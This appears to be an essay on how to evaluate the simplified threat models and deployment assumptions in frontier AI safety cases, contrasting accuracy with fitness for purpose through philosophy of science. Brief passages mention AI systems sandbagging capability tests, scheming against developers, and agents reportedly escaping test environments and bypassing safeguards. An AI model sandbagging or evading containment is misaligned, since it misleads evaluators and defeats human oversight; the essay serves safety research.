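# Accuracy or fitness for purpose: how to judge the simplified models in AI safety cases

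## What is a safety case, and which simplified models does it rest on?

A safety case is a document in which a developer or operator argues, step by step and with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms for decades. Since about 2024, AI companies and government institutes have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. No safety case can cover every detail, so each one relies on simplified models of the system, the people who might misuse it and the place where it will run. Parts of these models are false. A reviewer can judge them by how accurately they represent the world, or by whether they are good enough for the decision that relies on them.

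Safety cases grew out of accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. Regulators had traditionally told companies which design rules to follow. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the company, which knows its own technology best, has to show that it has met it. Much of the appeal for AI is that this approach suits industries that change faster than anyone can write rules for them.

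Habli and colleagues warn that preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 exposed this failing. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

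Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their sketch of a case for a frontier AI system, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The system counts as unsafe until the developer has argued otherwise. The scope specifies that anyone with a free online account can reach the system, that an AI assistant flags suspicious activity to a member of staff, and that the case expires once the system's abilities exceed a buffer the developer has allowed for future improvements. Statements like these about how and where people will use the system are deployment assumptions.

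The argument in a safety case often follows a format called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, and the top-level claim is the one the whole case exists to establish. Evidence includes test results, expert judgements and logs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as the rule that links what we know or assume to the claim in question.

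*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), the best-known AI example, relies mainly on two such rules. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones, and needs a side-claim that the list of parts is complete. Substitution swaps a claim about one thing for a claim about something similar that is easier to check, and needs a side-claim that the two are similar enough. Much of the simplifying happens in these side-claims. The format also lets writers record defeaters, which are specific doubts that undermine a claim or a step in the argument unless someone answers them.

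This structure is harder to apply to AI. Lee and colleagues point out that classical safety cases rely on precise specifications, known failure modes and a system that stays the same after certification. Developers of frontier AI discover what a system can do after training it, and its capabilities may change again with new tools or further training. They model the system largely from its behaviour in tests, while an aircraft engineer can work largely from the aircraft's design. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to this reliance on testing. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they fail to crash in tests.

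### Who uses safety cases in late 2026

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) explicitly requires safety cases for systems that reach "critical capability levels", abilities at which an AI system could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. The safety case supplements the risk assessment that Google reviews before external deployment. For systems that can greatly accelerate AI research, the review also covers high-risk internal use. Google treats a system below all the thresholds as acceptable because it should lack the abilities needed to cause serious harm. That reasoning is also an argument, but Google does not require a safety case that spells it out.

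Anthropic has used other names for much the same thing. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a requirement to write an "affirmative case" about the risk of AI systems pursuing misaligned goals, once a system passed a threshold of ability in AI research. A full rewrite of the policy later that month introduced regular Risk Reports, which cover the capabilities of the company's systems, how they might cause harm and the safeguards against that harm. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each of several thresholds, but Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further in one respect by calling for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any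 frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", since OpenAI doubts that they can easily be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Governments have done more to encourage safety cases than to require them. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme in 2024, but the UK, which pioneered safety cases, has no statute requiring one for frontier AI. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the absence of safety evidence before release among ten critical gaps in the UK's arrangements. Elsewhere, AI companies' own policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

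### One claim, from top to bottom

The template by Goemans and colleagues sets out an inability argument, which is that the AI system is safe because it lacks the abilities needed to cause the harm, even with every safeguard off. Other safety cases rest on the claim that safeguards restrain a capable system, or that a capable system will reliably behave well. The team, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute, chose inability because it is the simplest argument and the best understood.

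The template is now dated. In November 2024 it could still include the claim that no language model release had led to novel kinds of cyberattack. Two years later the Commons committee reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. The template remains useful because readers can see how each step of its argument connects to the next.

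The top-level claim in the cyber argument is that the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. Before making this claim, the developer has already separated cyber risk from biological weapons, loss of control and other dangers, and has assumed that if each risk is acceptable on its own, the total is acceptable too. Goemans and colleagues did not define "unacceptable" with a number because they judged that a numerical threshold would suggest more rigour than the field had.

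The first split is between conventional cyberattacks and novel ones. These categories cover every attack by definition, since any attack that nobody has foreseen counts as novel, and Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for this claim of completeness. For novel attacks, the developer offers a monitoring programme, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. Feakins and colleagues fault this step for placing evidence directly under a claim with no argument in between. The criticism is fair, because a plan to notice new attacks supports the claim that the developer will respond to them, not the claim that there is no risk. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters: harm may occur too quickly for monitoring to catch it, and a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

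Conventional attacks divide further into threat models, which the template calls risk models, each combining an actor, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The worry is that the system raises this person to the next skill tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Developers need to test at least the "easiest" threat models, which require the least sophisticated abilities. The simplification is to assume that a system without these abilities is unlikely to have more sophisticated ones. This assumption could fail for an AI system with uneven skills.

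Nobody can test an AI system on a real power grid, so the developer next picks proxy tasks, which stand in for the real activity. Here they are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a string of characters, the flag, hidden in a target system. They are easy to grade because the player either finds the flag or doesn't. But this means using a puzzle with a known solution to represent a live network that people are defending. Whether such tasks err on the safe side is a separate question, but Goemans and colleagues note that a developer in a hurry to release has reason to pick tasks at which its system does badly.

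To interpret a score, the developer needs to know how well a non-expert and an apprentice would do on the same challenges with only an internet search to help them. The developer can get this from experiments or expert estimates. In the experiments, volunteers stand in for attackers, although their motives and practical constraints may differ from those of real attackers.

The lowest claim is specific enough to check against test results. It might be, for instance, that the AI system did not score higher than the apprentice baseline on the vulnerability discovery tasks. This supports the claims above it only if the measured score reflects what the system can really do. Goemans and colleagues consider two ways in which it might not. The testers may have tried too little, with poor prompts or without the tools that an attacker would add, or the system may have underperformed on purpose, which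 researchers call sandbagging. They add a side-claim that these are all the key sources of the problem, and again give no evidence for it.

### Four kinds of model

The simplifications along this chain belong to models of four different things. (The word "model" also names the AI system itself; the models at issue here are the simplified pictures.)

| What the model represents | The picture in the cyber template | What the picture may miss |
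|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Its score under thorough testing shows its full ability | Abilities that the testers failed to draw out |
| Its surroundings and oversight | Monitors notice new attacks, and the developer reacts in time | Very fast harm; copies of an open system that no one can recall |
| The attacker or the route to harm | A technical non-expert looks for flaws in infrastructure | Attack methods that governments keep secret |
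| The link between test and real use | Success at capture-the-flag predicts success against real targets | Skills that matter in an attack and not in a puzzle |

Keeping these four models separate is useful because different people can check them. Testers can probe a model of the AI system. Checking a model of the attacker requires knowledge that intelligence agencies often hold, so Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities. The link between test and use is the most awkward to check, because the direct method is to compare test scores with real attacks, which the developer is trying to prevent.

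### Four ways to depart from the full truth

Critics of a safety case tend to call everything questionable in it an "assumption". The word then covers four things that need different defences.

Abstraction means leaving something out of a model. The cyber template covers how much an AI system raises an attacker's skill but omits how many more attacks the same person could launch with its help, which Goemans and colleagues list as future work. Even if everything in the case about skill is true, the developer still has to show that the omission doesn't change the conclusion.

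An idealisation is a statement that its user knows to be false. The template sorts attackers into a few tiers and gives each tier a characteristic level of skill, so that one threshold can separate the non-expert from the apprentice. Anyone who uses the tiers knows that real attackers vary by degrees and in several skills at once. More research will not make the tiered description true, so the developer has to defend using it even though it is false.

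An assumption, in the strict sense, is an unproved claim taken as given. One example is the side-claim that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only key reasons for a misleadingly low score. This claim may well be true, and evidence could settle whether it is.

Approximation means being slightly off. Suppose the developer estimates the apprentice's score at 40% when it is actually 42%. The estimate is off by two percentage points, and a margin of safety can cover an error of that size.

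Whether a statement is called an assumption or an idealisation depends on what people know as well as on what the statement means. An assumption becomes an idealisation when someone shows that it is false and the developer still keeps it in the safety case.

Idealisation is the hard case because the usual ways of handling uncertainty do not work for it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats every substantiated claim as 100% true, although a real developer would be more confident of some claims than of others. They suggest giving each claim a probability and carrying the probabilities up through the structure. That would help with assumptions. But an idealisation is known to be false, so its probability is zero, and an argument that needs all its premises to be true would then give its conclusion no support.

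*Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) describes the claim that a system is safe as fallible knowledge, which one can be justified in believing even though it may turn out to be mistaken. Kaas and Habli observe that a formal argument guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true, and that the informal arguments in safety cases rarely establish anything with certainty. This accounts for premises that might be false, but not for idealisations, which the developer already knows to be false when writing the case. Yet a rule that rejected every safety case with a false premise would probably reject all of them, including those for reactors and aircraft. How can an argument support a decision to deploy if the developer knows that one of its premises is false?

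## What does it mean to judge a model by accuracy, and what by fitness for purpose?

Whether a false premise ruins a safety case depends on what a reviewer expects of a model. A reviewer who expects it to describe the world accurately will count every idealisation as a defect, while one who expects it to help someone reach a correct decision will object only to idealisations that lead to a wrong one. Philosophers of science have developed both standards, mostly for models of climate and groundwater, and much of their reasoning also applies to threat models and deployment assumptions.

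### The accuracy view

On the accuracy view, a model is better the more accurately and completely it represents its target, the part of the world it stands for. Knuuttila (2011), in *Modelling and representing*, describes this as the idea that a scientific representation should be as accurate as possible, and the philosopher Paul Teller called it the "Perfect Model Model". Modellers don't expect to achieve a perfect and complete representation, but they can rank two models by how far each falls short of one.

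This standard has practical advantages. A reviewer can check a model one feature at a time and add up the results. The reviewer also doesn't need to know who will use the model or what for, because neither affects its accuracy. A reviewer applying this standard to the cyber template would compare the tiers of attacker with the real spread of skills and mark the template down for every mismatch.

### Why nobody can verify a model of an open system

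Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that even if a developer aims for the truth, no one can show that the model has reached it. At the time, the US government was planning to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and researchers working on the project often called their computer models "verified" or "validated".

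The argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. In mathematics, which is closed, the meaning of every symbol is fixed, so a proof can settle whether a statement is true. A model of a natural system, which is open, also relies on inputs that nobody fully knows and on background assumptions that may fail. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of someone who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker goes out because of a death in the family. The statement was incomplete because it left out circumstances the speaker had not foreseen. Groundwater models are incomplete in a similar way. They require a value for how easily water flows through each block of rock, often metres or kilometres across, but most measurements come from much smaller samples. Drilling enough holes to measure everything could change the flow itself.

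A good match with observations does not show that a model is true. Suppose an author plans to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. Finding the author at home revising doesn't show that it is raining. Concluding that a model is true because its prediction came true is the same mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel out so that it appears correct. Modellers also tend to adjust a model until it fits, which Oreskes and colleagues call "forced empirical adequacy". They cite a review of five studies that compared earlier predictions with what later happened, in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately.

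Observations can still "confirm" a model, but only partially, by making it more probable. Oreskes and colleagues see models as mainly useful for guiding further study, for example by showing which unknowns affect the result most. They advise scientists to be suspicious when asked to use a model to validate a predetermined result. A safety team is in much the same position when its release date is already set.

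Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists considered model validation essential and others impossible, while a third group held that models can only be invalidated. The dispute is partly about words, since "valid" can mean either true or acceptable for a certain use.

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, shares the worry about overconfidence and also thinks it is a mistake to talk of "confirming" a model. Modellers usually know from the outset that some of their assumptions are false, and no observation can make a known falsehood more probable. If people think a good fit confirms the whole model, they will trust its other results too, including those that its false assumptions distort. Suppose a model that divides attackers into skill tiers accurately predicts volunteers' scores on capture-the-flag challenges. A developer who regards the tiers as "confirmed" might then use them to estimate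 how real attackers would fare against a defended network, where patience and teamwork may matter more than puzzle-solving.

Parker suggests testing something narrower than the model as a whole: whether it resembles its target in particular respects, whether a particular assumption still in doubt is true, or whether the model is adequate for a purpose. Parker develops the last option.

### Adequacy, fitness and the problem space

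A purpose, for Parker, is a goal. The final goal is often practical, such as protecting a region from floods, while the model's contribution is to help people learn something they need to know to get there. Parker defines two kinds of adequacy:

- **In an instance of use:** a model M is adequate for purpose P if and only if using M on that occasion results in the user achieving P.
- **In a type of use:** M is adequate for P if and only if people who use M in situations of that type are very likely to achieve P.

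Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether human greenhouse gas emissions caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often give wrong answers about other changes in the climate.

Parker illustrates a type of use with a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether the water at certain places on the coast will exceed hazardous levels in the next 48 hours. They follow a set procedure, in a climate like today's and without power cuts. If the model is adequate for this type of use, forecasters who work in this way are very likely to be right. How likely they must be to be right depends partly on how important the goal is. The definition concerns what would happen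 if people used the model, so a model can meet it before anyone has used it in a hurricane.

A release that harms nobody shows at most that a threat model was adequate in one instance. The release may have caused no harm only because no capable attacker took an interest. A safety case covers a type of use, so its models need to be adequate for that type of use.

A model is either adequate for a purpose or not, but fitness comes in degrees. Parker ranks the possible achievements from the least that would be acceptable, P<sub>min</sub>, to the most that anyone wants, P<sub>max</sub>. A model is fitter if it is adequate for a higher-ranking achievement. If the purpose is to teach students geography, for example, any gain in knowledge counts as success, and a model that reliably produces a larger gain is fitter. For a threat model, the minimum might be to lead to the right release decision. A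 fitter threat model would also rank the routes to harm correctly, so that the developer knew which safeguard to strengthen first.

An adequate model has to suit its target, user, method, background circumstances and goal all at once. Parker calls this combination a problem space, and an adequate model is a solution within it. A model with very accurate equations can fail because its users cannot find the explanation in them. Another can fail because one of its idealisations amplifies errors in the data, although it would work well with data collected by a different method.

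The table fills in the five places for the storm-surge model and for a threat model like the one in the cyber template, with plausible details added.

| Place | Storm-surge model | Threat model for a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Sea level along the US coast when a hurricane is near | Non-experts who might attack critical infrastructure with the AI system's help |
| User | Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center | The developer's safety team and the managers who approve releases |
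| Method | A set procedure for making forecasts with the model | Score the system on proxy tasks and compare it with a cybersecurity apprentice |
| Circumstances | Today's climate; computers that have power | Access only through the developer's own service; working monitors; no major new attack tools |
| Goal | Predict whether water will exceed hazardous levels within 48 hours | Judge correctly whether release would create an unacceptable cyber risk |

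A change in any one row can make the model inadequate, even if its description of attackers stays as accurate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) assumes that a developer needs one month to notice a growing risk and change the deployment before the risk passes a threshold. The month is an arbitrary placeholder for each developer's own conservative estimate. But if the developer publishes the system's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), no reaction time is short enough, because nobody can recall the copies.

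The goal also needs spelling out. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which expands part of the cyber template, mentions the possible defeater that the argument might consider only monetary harms. Even excellent estimates of financial loss could be inadequate for a decision that also concerns deaths.

How accurate a model needs to be also depends on the form of the argument. Lee and colleagues distinguish comparative arguments, that a system is no worse than another, from threshold arguments, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a threat model underestimates every attacker's persistence, and this halves the estimated risk of both the old system and the new one. The comparison is still correct, but the risk estimate in the threshold argument is too low by a factor of two.

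Parker also notes that the tool under evaluation is sometimes a set of models. Safety cases usually rely on such a set, and each threat model in it may be adequate for its own question even though the set is inadequate for the decision. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that safety cases may leave out important threat models. It suggests reviewing safety cases alongside "risk cases", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous.

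### Assessing adequacy when nobody may stage the event

Parker describes four ways to find out whether a model is adequate. Some of them are much more available than others when the event in question is a catastrophe.

An evaluator can look at how a model is built. A climate model that represents the ocean as a simple slab without currents cannot be used to predict how currents will change as the planet warms, so an evaluator can reject it for that purpose without running it. Evaluators can also check models of catastrophes this way, because the check requires only the model and some knowledge of its subject. For example, a reviewer could reject a threat model in which every attacker works alone if the decision depends on the risk from organised groups. Showing that a model is adequate is harder to do this way. Learning that mice share certain biochemical pathways with humans gives some support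 to using them in a drug trial, but does not show that the trial will give the right answer.

The evaluator can also test a model's components. Engineers sometimes decide in advance how well each part must perform, for example that its results must lie within 5% of the observed values. Developers can test some parts of a threat model this way. They can measure how apprentices score on the proxy tasks, and send harmless imitation attacks past the monitors to see how many they catch. Developers have little to measure for other parts, such as how many people would attempt a catastrophic attack.

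Direct testing means using the model in a sample of situations of the relevant type and checking whether its users achieve the goal. This works for predicting the output of wind turbines, because tomorrow's output is easy to measure. But nobody wants to wait for a nuclear reactor breach to learn whether a model of radioactive fallout works. The same is true of models of catastrophic AI misuse. And if a developer withholds a system because a threat model indicates danger, nobody finds out whether releasing it would have been safe.

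Waiting for a bad outcome is also a weak test when the outcome is rare. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand, the probability of ten years without one is about 99%. If the yearly chance is one in ten, which would be intolerable, that probability is still about 35%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of less than three.

That leaves indirect testing, in which the evaluator checks how the model performs in other situations. For example, scientists can test a fallout model on how other materials spread in other places. How strong this evidence is depends on how the test differs from the real use. If the tests took place on flat land and the reactor stands among hills, success provides only weak support. For almost any AI threat model, evaluators can run similar tests using proxy tasks, past attacks and small incidents. Someone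 still has to argue that the test cases resemble the catastrophe closely enough, which Parker acknowledges is sometimes hard to judge.

Luo and Chua (2026) argue that philosophers have set too high a standard for checking an idealisation against something more realistic. Using examples from physics, they identify checks within one model, checks between models and checks that use measurement. In a safety case, a developer who lacks a complete and true picture of attackers could still split the apprentice tier into five finer tiers and see whether the release decision changes, or compare the tiers with a detailed model of a single attack.

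After these checks, the evaluator has to combine the results. Parker discusses a study by Haasnoot and colleagues, who used a simplified model to compare water policies for the Rhine delta to the end of this century. They could not test the model directly, so they checked whether it included the right variables, whether it ran fast enough to compare many policies within a five-year programme, and whether it correctly placed past lake levels above or below damaging thresholds. They also asked experts and local stakeholders whether its responses to changes in the dikes were plausible. The answers were favourable and the team judged the model adequate, but did not explain why these answers were enough. Parker notes that evaluators often leave this last step implicit. The safety case format has an advantage here because its side-claims make this step explicit, and reviewers can challenge them.

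### How this differs from checking accuracy

Parker identifies four differences between the two kinds of assessment. The most obvious is that an evaluator judging adequacy has to consider users, methods and circumstances as well as the target, and each adds uncertainty. But the evaluator can ignore features of the target that don't matter to the goal, whereas a general accuracy score may include them all.

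*When Does AI for PDEs Yield Scientific Evidence?* (2026) expresses this difference in symbols for AI systems that solve partial differential equations, which physicists use to describe heat, fluids and much else. An accuracy score, q(A; R, K), measures how well an output A agrees with a reference solution R, satisfies tested constraints K, or both. A separate function, W(A; O, C, H, E), represents whether the output is good enough evidence, which depends on the object of study O, the claim C, the assumptions H and the standard of evidence E. Since the two functions have different inputs, q does not in general determine W, and someone has to supply an argument that connects the score to the claim. An argument is also needed to connect a capture-the-flag score to the claim that a system is safe to release.

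Another difference is that a reviewer often cannot judge the parts of a model separately, because errors in one part may compensate for errors in another. Suppose that 100 people a year will attempt an attack with the AI system's help and 2% of them will succeed, which makes two successful attacks. A threat model that assumes 200 people and a success rate of 1% also gives two. If a reviewer corrects the number of people to 100 but leaves the success rate at 1%, the estimate falls to one, so the model gives a worse answer even though it contains fewer errors.

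Leaving the original model alone is not safe either. If wider access adds another 50 attackers, the true figure rises to three, but the model gives only 2.5. Oreskes and colleagues point out that modellers often cannot know that errors have cancelled. A developer who relies on cancellation should therefore be able to explain why it happens and when it will continue. Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, criticises the related habit of dividing a model into accurate and inaccurate parts, then defending the inaccurate ones by claiming that they distort only what is irrelevant. Rice argues that this defence needs assumptions that models do not typically satisfy.

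Because a model's errors can cancel out, it is also unclear what a good test result would look like. All of an accurate model's results should fit the observations closely, but if a model is merely adequate, its intermediate results may fit well or badly, depending on whether it succeeds because its errors are small or because large errors cancel out. The evaluator therefore needs a hypothesis about how the model succeeds before counting a mismatch in one part for or against it.

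Finally, an accurate model should fit accurate observations everywhere, but a model that is adequate for its purpose may do worse after a small change in how people use it. A weather model can give good forecasts with one set of starting data and poor ones with a reduced set. Similarly, a threat model that worked when a safety team had a month for testing may not work when the team has a week.

### Objections to judging by purpose

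This standard may be so demanding that evaluators will rarely know whether a model meets it. Parker conceded in *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009) that it considerably complicates the evaluation of climate models. Katzav goes further in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, which restates an argument from 2014. He argues that scientists need quantitative knowledge of the climate to learn what a model's past successes imply about its uncertain predictions, but their main source of such knowledge is the models themselves, "So, we are stuck." For instance, climate models from around 2010 could simulate a collapse of the Atlantic ocean circulation only with about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates for past collapses. Scientists had no well-supported estimate of how this flaw would affect predictions for this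 century, and the models' success in reproducing past temperatures didn't help them make one.

Katzav proposes asking instead whether a model's results are "real possibilities", meaning roughly that we have no good reason to rule them out. Parker replies that showing what is possible is also a purpose, just an easier one to achieve. If evaluators cannot tell whether a model predicts warming within a certain margin, they can ask whether it is adequate for showing what might happen. If they cannot establish that it is adequate for any purpose of interest, that reflects the limits of current knowledge rather than a flaw in the standard.

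Dethier (2023) raised a different objection to Katzav's approach in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*, arguing that idealisation alone does not make a model unreliable, so critics need specific reasons to distrust each model. Katzav accepts that idealised models can be reliable but maintains that the real problem is that we have no way to tell whether they are. Katzav's position seems stronger where the flaws are large and nobody can estimate their effects, as with the ocean circulation.

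Parker's reply works less well for safety cases than for climate science. Someone who wants to issue a warning can reasonably switch to an easier purpose, because a threat model is useful if it reveals a real possibility of disaster. But a developer who wants to release a system has to show that disaster is sufficiently unlikely, and a list of possibilities cannot show that. If nobody can tell whether the threat model is adequate for this harder purpose, the developer has not made the case. Under the rule that a system counts as unsafe until someone has argued otherwise, the developer should not release it.

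Others may think the standard is too narrow, since scientists sometimes just want an accurate representation. Parker answers that accurate representation can itself be the purpose. Evaluators can also study a model's accuracy first and decide later what it is good for. This reply is sound, but it makes the view less distinctive, because anyone who favours accuracy can now call accuracy their purpose.

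Another objection is that evaluators will blame models for other people's failings. For example, a release committee might read only the summary of an excellent 400-page threat model and draw the wrong conclusion. Parker would call the model inadequate only for that use, and it might still serve a specialist very well. Decision-makers need to know whether the model will work in their situation. The verdict doesn't imply that anyone should change the model, since giving the committee more time may be the better remedy.

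The most serious objection to judging models by fitness for purpose is that it obscures the value of accuracy by treating ease of use as equal to truth. On this view, only accuracy will matter once computers are powerful enough. Parker agrees that accurate models are desirable for many purposes but expects some reasons for simplicity to remain, such as the limits of human understanding. Morrison and Harvard likewise caution that more complex and detailed climate models are not necessarily more adequate for their purpose.

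There is still a good argument for accuracy beyond the immediate purpose. Researchers on the Yucca Mountain project held that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, and that testing it on anything else was a waste. Oreskes and colleagues replied that success in varied tests supports the ideas behind a model, while failures show its limits. They also objected that the researchers had taken the adequacy of the regulations for granted, which raises the question of who sets the purpose.

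Judging models by their purpose can even give evaluators a reason to discard alarming results. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* describes how climate scientists handled a generation of models in which some gave unusually high estimates of warming. The scientists excluded some models or gave them less weight when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. The paper presents this as a case of judging models by their purpose. Katzav doubts that it is wise to play down extreme predictions when the worry is that the models explore extremes too little. Safety teams face the same temptation to play down a frightening result when only one threat model out of ten produces it.

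Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, raises a different problem, which concerns extending Parker's approach to models of data. Using an example from research on microbes, Wallis argues that the extended approach can break down when the people who generate data are not the people who use them. A similar problem could arise for threat models. If a government institute publishes a threat model for any developer to adopt, it cannot specify the user, the method or the circumstances in advance. The institute can check certain features for accuracy and state where the model has not been tried, but each developer would have to assess the model's adequacy again.

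### Where the two views overlap

Reviewers using either standard often ask the same questions. The storm-surge model probably works in part because it is accurate enough about the physical processes that control the surge. Accuracy is part of some purposes, such as making a correct prediction for roughly the right reasons. Where direct tests are impossible, an evaluator has to rely largely on evidence that the model is right about the relevant features. Oreskes and colleagues hold that when public safety is at stake, the modeller has to show how closely the model corresponds to the world and where the correspondence ends. Someone who judges by purpose can accept this requirement for the features that affect the decision.

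The two views disagree about the remaining features. On the accuracy view, sorting attackers into sharp tiers makes a model worse, whatever its use. Parker's account allows deliberate misrepresentation where it helps. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls untruths that aid understanding in this way "felicitous falsehoods". How much falsehood is tolerable can change with a test result. If apprentices solve about 40% of the challenges and the AI system solves 5%, the boundary between the tiers can be very rough without affecting the decision. But if the system solves 38%, the developer needs to know precisely where the boundary lies and whether real attackers' skills have a boundary there.

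## Can a model that is known to be false still justify a safety claim?

A false model can help justify a safety claim if it is combined with a true premise that the model's errors either don't affect the conclusion or shift it in a known direction. Most philosophers who defend false models are concerned with understanding the world, so their arguments need an extra step before they can support a decision to deploy an AI system.

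### Why Elgin would keep some falsehoods

Catherine Elgin argued against the traditional philosophical view that a statement must be true to be acceptable in serious inquiry, first in a 2004 article and then in the book *True Enough* (2017). By that standard, Elgin argues, much of science would be unacceptable, because scientists openly rely on models they know to be false. They expect to replace these models one day, but with better models rather than "the unvarnished truth".

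In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) calls a falsehood "felicitous" if, by misrepresenting its target, it lets people see something about the target that they would otherwise miss, and does so for a reason rather than by luck. Nobody has to believe the falsehood. In *Replies*, Elgin (2020) distinguishes believing a statement from accepting it. People accept a statement if they are prepared to reason from it or act on it when they want to learn or understand something.

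One of Elgin's main examples is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT. Here p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, give a derivation that shows where the falsehood comes in:

1. Assume that the gas consists of N particles that exert no forces on one another.
2. Each particle can then be anywhere in the container, wherever the others are. The partition function Z, which is a weighted count of the states available to the gas, is therefore proportional to V<sup>N</sup> at a given temperature.
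3. The pressure equals kT times the rate at which ln Z rises with volume, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Since ln V<sup>N</sup> is N ln V, that rate is N/V.
4. So p = NkT/V. This is the ideal gas law, because Nk equals nR.

The assumption that there are no forces is false, since real molecules attract and repel one another. Physicists can do without it by using the virial equation:

pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V<sup>2</sup> + D/V<sup>3</sup> + …

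B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for triplets, and so on. In a hot, thin gas, the molecules are so far apart that these extra terms almost vanish. Even for carbon dioxide at room temperature and normal atmospheric pressure, the correction is only about half a per cent.

Elgin thinks physicists have good reason to keep the ideal gas law even though the virial equation is more accurate. When a calculation that ignores the forces between molecules gives the right pressure, physicists learn that those forces hardly affect the relationship between pressure, volume and temperature. The virial equation contains this information too, but it also includes terms that barely change the result, and readers may wonder why those terms are there.

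Some felicitous falsehoods are not close to the truth. Biologists model a species as if it had infinitely many members when they want to see how genes spread without the effects of chance. No real population is nearly infinite, so a margin of error does not account for this falsehood as it does for an approximation.

But Elgin does not accept every instructive fiction. A felicitous falsehood is part of a whole account of a subject, and that account has to be tethered to the facts. Elgin compares a model to a paint sample, which has a colour and draws attention to it. Similarly, the gas law draws attention to a relationship that real gases have, and physicists can check that relationship with a pressure gauge.

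The account must also be coherent, meaning that its parts support one another and the whole is at least as reasonable as any available alternative. Elgin applies this test to the Central Park Five, teenagers whom New York courts wrongly convicted over a 1989 attack. Their confessions contradicted one another, and they could not have got from one crime scene to the other in time. Anyone could therefore see that the prosecution's account failed as a whole without settling whether each piece of evidence was true.

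Two felicitous falsehoods may be useless when combined, whereas two true statements are still true together. Physicists model an atomic nucleus as a liquid drop for some problems and as a rigid shell for others, but it makes no sense to say that it is both. This is a problem for safety cases, which combine many models in one argument. One branch of the argument might assume that the AI system does its best in tests, so that its scores show its full ability. Another might assume that the system is scheming against its developer, so that the safeguards are tested against the worst case. Each assumption may suit its own branch, but a developer who relies on both for a single conclusion has to explain how they fit together.

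### Do the true parts do all the work?

The philosopher Michael Strevens defends idealisations more modestly. As Elgin describes his view, an idealisation is harmless if it distorts only what makes no difference to the behaviour the model is used to explain. Setting the forces between molecules to zero is a vivid way to show that they are irrelevant. Elgin replies that this only shows that scientists are allowed to ignore the forces, and thinks they ought to ignore them because too much detail hides the pattern.

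Sullivan and Khalifa argue that the false parts of a model contribute only convenience. For each example, they identify what the idealisation makes easier to calculate or notice, show that a more accurate model could deliver the same insight with more effort, and argue that the idealisation works only to the extent that it approximates the accurate model. The ideal gas law fits this pattern. Anyone with enough patience can see from the virial equation that the extra terms vanish in a thin gas. If they did not vanish, it would be wrong to treat the forces between molecules as irrelevant, as the ideal gas law does.

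Sullivan and Khalifa also doubt that making something stand out is valuable in itself, since the products of bias and illusion can stand out too. They imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by pretending that gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. The story leads them to a truth, but it has no scientific merit. Sullivan and Khalifa suspect that philosophers confuse a model that is easy to follow with one that helps people understand the world, even though many crackpot theories are easy to follow.

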